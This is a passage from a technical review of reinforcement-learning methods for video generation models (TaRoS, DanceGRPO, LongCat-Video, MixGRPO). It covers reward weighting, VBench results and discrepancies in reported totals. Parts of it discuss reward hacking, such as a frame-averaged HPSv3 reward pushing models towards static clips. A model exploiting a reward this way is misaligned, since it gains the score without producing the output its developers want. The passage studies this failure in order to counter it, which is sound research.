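2. For each rating $j$, compute the group's mean score $\bar r_j$ and its spread, using the Hoyer index,

$$S(r_j) = \frac{\sqrt G - \|r_j\|_1/\|r_j\|_2}{\sqrt G - 1},$$

which is 0 when all $G$ clips have the same score and 1 when only one clip has a score above zero.

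3. Combine the two into a utility,

$$g_j = h(\bar r_j - \tau_j) + \beta\,\big[S(r_j) - S(r_{j+1})\big],$$

where $h$ is a smooth step such as a sigmoid, $\tau_j$ is a threshold and $\beta$ sets the importance of spread. For the last rating, $S(r_{j+1})$ is zero.

4. Turn the utilities into weights that add up to 1, $w_j = e^{g_j}/\sum_\ell e^{g_\ell}$.
5. Add up the weighted scores of each clip, and only then subtract the group mean and divide by the standard deviation.

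An example with four clips shows how this differs from DanceGRPO. Visual quality is saturated, while motion still varies a lot.

| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Motion quality | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Advantage under DanceGRPO | −0.26 | +0.37 | −0.37 | +0.26 |
| Advantage under TaRoS | −1.27 | −0.62 | +0.62 | +1.27 |

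DanceGRPO normalises each rating separately, so a difference of 0.01 in visual quality counts as much as a difference of 0.40 in motion. It therefore ranks clip 2 best and clip 3 worst. TaRoS correctly ranks the clips by motion.

However, the weights contribute almost nothing to this result. With an ordinary sigmoid, thresholds of 0.75 and $\beta = 0.3$, they are 0.51 for visual quality and 0.49 for motion. Visual quality, the saturated rating, gets slightly more weight because the first term of the utility favours ratings with a high average. The ranking improves because TaRoS adds the scores before normalising them, so a rating that barely varies has little effect on the sum. The drawback, which DanceGRPO avoids, is that a rating on a wider scale would dominate the others.

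This may not explain the experimental results. Li, Liang and colleagues say their DanceGRPO baseline sums the rewards directly, which could mean either order. If the baseline also added raw scores first, the improvement must have come from the weights.

| Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B | Judge | VBench, quality | VBench, prompt match | VBench, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 83.15 | 65.31 | 79.58 |
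| DanceGRPO | VideoAlign | 82.81 | 66.06 | 79.46 |
| DanceGRPO | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 82.83 | 66.22 | 79.72 |
| TaRoS | VideoAlign | 83.23 | 66.26 | 79.84 |
| TaRoS | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.03 | 67.32 | 79.90 |
| TaRoS | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.66 | 68.15 | 80.56 |

DanceGRPO improves prompt match here but lowers quality, the opposite of what happened in Ni and colleagues' run. Different rewards may explain the discrepancy, if Li, Liang and colleagues included a rating for prompt match, as they did in a smaller test. DanceGRPO's total of 79.72 doesn't match its components, which give 79.51. If the components are right, DanceGRPO ended slightly below the base model with both judges. TaRoS scores higher than DanceGRPO with either judge, slightly with VideoAlign and by about a point with Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

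The smaller test used VideoAlign's three ratings. DanceGRPO raised motion quality and prompt match but lowered visual quality from 3.448 to 3.412. TaRoS raised all three, bringing visual quality to 3.501. The goals therefore conflicted in this test, but only slightly.

Results on larger models are mixed. On Wan2.1-T2V-14B with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, TaRoS raised the VBench total from 81.46 to 82.09, but aesthetic quality fell from 65.3 to 60.7. With VideoAlign, the paper reports a total of 81.58, but the total calculated from the component scores is 81.28, below the base model's 81.46. For HunyuanVideo, the paper lists nine of VBench's sixteen measures, and all nine improved. Neither model has a DanceGRPO run for comparison.

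In a user study, 65 people each judged 20 pairs of clips. For visual quality, they preferred TaRoS in 52% of judgements and the original Wan model in 17%, with similar results for motion and prompt match. The study shows that training helped, but it doesn't compare TaRoS with DanceGRPO. Li, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't completely eliminate reward hacking.

### Four rewards in a released model

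LongCat-Video is a useful case because its developers trained a full-scale model, with 13.6 billion parameters, and released the weights. They used four rewards with equal weights:

| Reward | How it scores a clip | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, general | Average over all frames, with the fixed prompt "A high-quality image" | Visual quality alone |
| HPSv3, percentile | Scores of the best 30% of frames, with the clip's own caption | Match to the caption, without a penalty for content that changes over time |
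| Motion quality | A VideoAlign model, fine-tuned on the team's own annotations, that sees the clip in greyscale | Movement, without a preference for certain colours |
| Text alignment | A second fine-tuned VideoAlign model, in colour | Match to the prompt over the whole clip |

Some evidence supports the greyscale input. When the team trained the motion scorer on colour videos instead, its error on new videos began to rise earlier, a sign that it was memorising details of the training set.

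The risk in the general HPSv3 reward follows from its formula. If $r(x_f)$ is the score of frame $f$, a clip of $F$ frames earns

$$R = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} r(x_f).$$

Shuffling the frames wouldn't change this average, so it contains no information about movement. A still clip that repeats the best frame always scores at least as high as the original. The percentile reward doesn't prevent this, because it also scores frames one at a time.

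According to the team, training on HPSv3 alone pushed the model towards static clips, and adding the motion reward counteracted this while HPSv3 kept improving visual quality. This is the closest the report comes to showing what happens without one of the rewards, and the evidence is a set of example frames. The balance also depends on a motion scorer that penalises stillness. VideoReward's motion score rewarded stillness on edited videos, so the team's additional annotations may have been essential.

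In addition to the rewards, the team used two other safeguards, shared starting noise and a KL penalty rescaled so that a given change in velocity is penalized equally at every noise level. The rescaled penalty is proportional to the plain squared difference that *UniGRPO* later used to keep Bagel's textures realistic.

For each reward, the team also stopped dividing by each group's own standard deviation and instead used the largest of any group in the batch, reasoning that tightly clustered scores are less reliable. If the wide group from the earlier example had the largest standard deviation, the tight group's advantages would shrink to a fiftieth of their usual size. The team credits this change with more stable training. Because the team used so many measures at once, it is hard to tell how much combining rewards contributed by itself.

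On text-to-video prompts, human raters scored the finished model's overall quality above that of Wan2.2-T2V-A14B and below that of Google's Veo 3. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of GRPO, because the models also differ in data, architecture and pretraining.

### Does adding noise at fewer steps cause collapse?

MixGRPO, another method that saves computation, adds noise at only some of the denoising steps and uses the ODE sampler for the rest, so GRPO has to train on only the noisy steps. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation*, warn that in video MixGRPO "tends to suffer from reward collapse when the stochastic subset is small". They give no figures or examples, and "collapse" could mean that the reward itself fell, which would be a training breakdown rather than reward hacking.

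The number of noisy steps is unlikely to be the whole cause, because their own remedy uses only one per clip. Each prompt in a batch gets a different noisy step, so an update still covers many noise levels, and a correction evens out gradient sizes across them. LongCat-Video also used a single noisy step, drawn at random for each prompt from the first six of sixteen, and its rewards kept rising. MixGRPO instead moves a window of noisy steps along the path. With a small window, every prompt trains the same few noise levels at once, which may be why training becomes unstable.

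Xue, Fu and colleagues used no KL penalty. They relied on four rewards (video aesthetics, image aesthetics, motion and prompt match) and adjusted the weights by hand because the goals interfered with each other. Emphasising prompt match sometimes made clips look less natural, and emphasising motion or aesthetics weakened the match to the prompt. They also trained the reward model partly on outputs from different stages of reinforcement learning, which could help it recognise exploits as they develop.

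On their internal video model, the reinforcement learning stage improved the overall result in human comparisons by 31%. Visual and motion quality improved a great deal, but prompt match improved only modestly, which they attribute to an inaccurate reward model. The original HunyuanVideo run left out prompt match because its rating was too unstable to train on.
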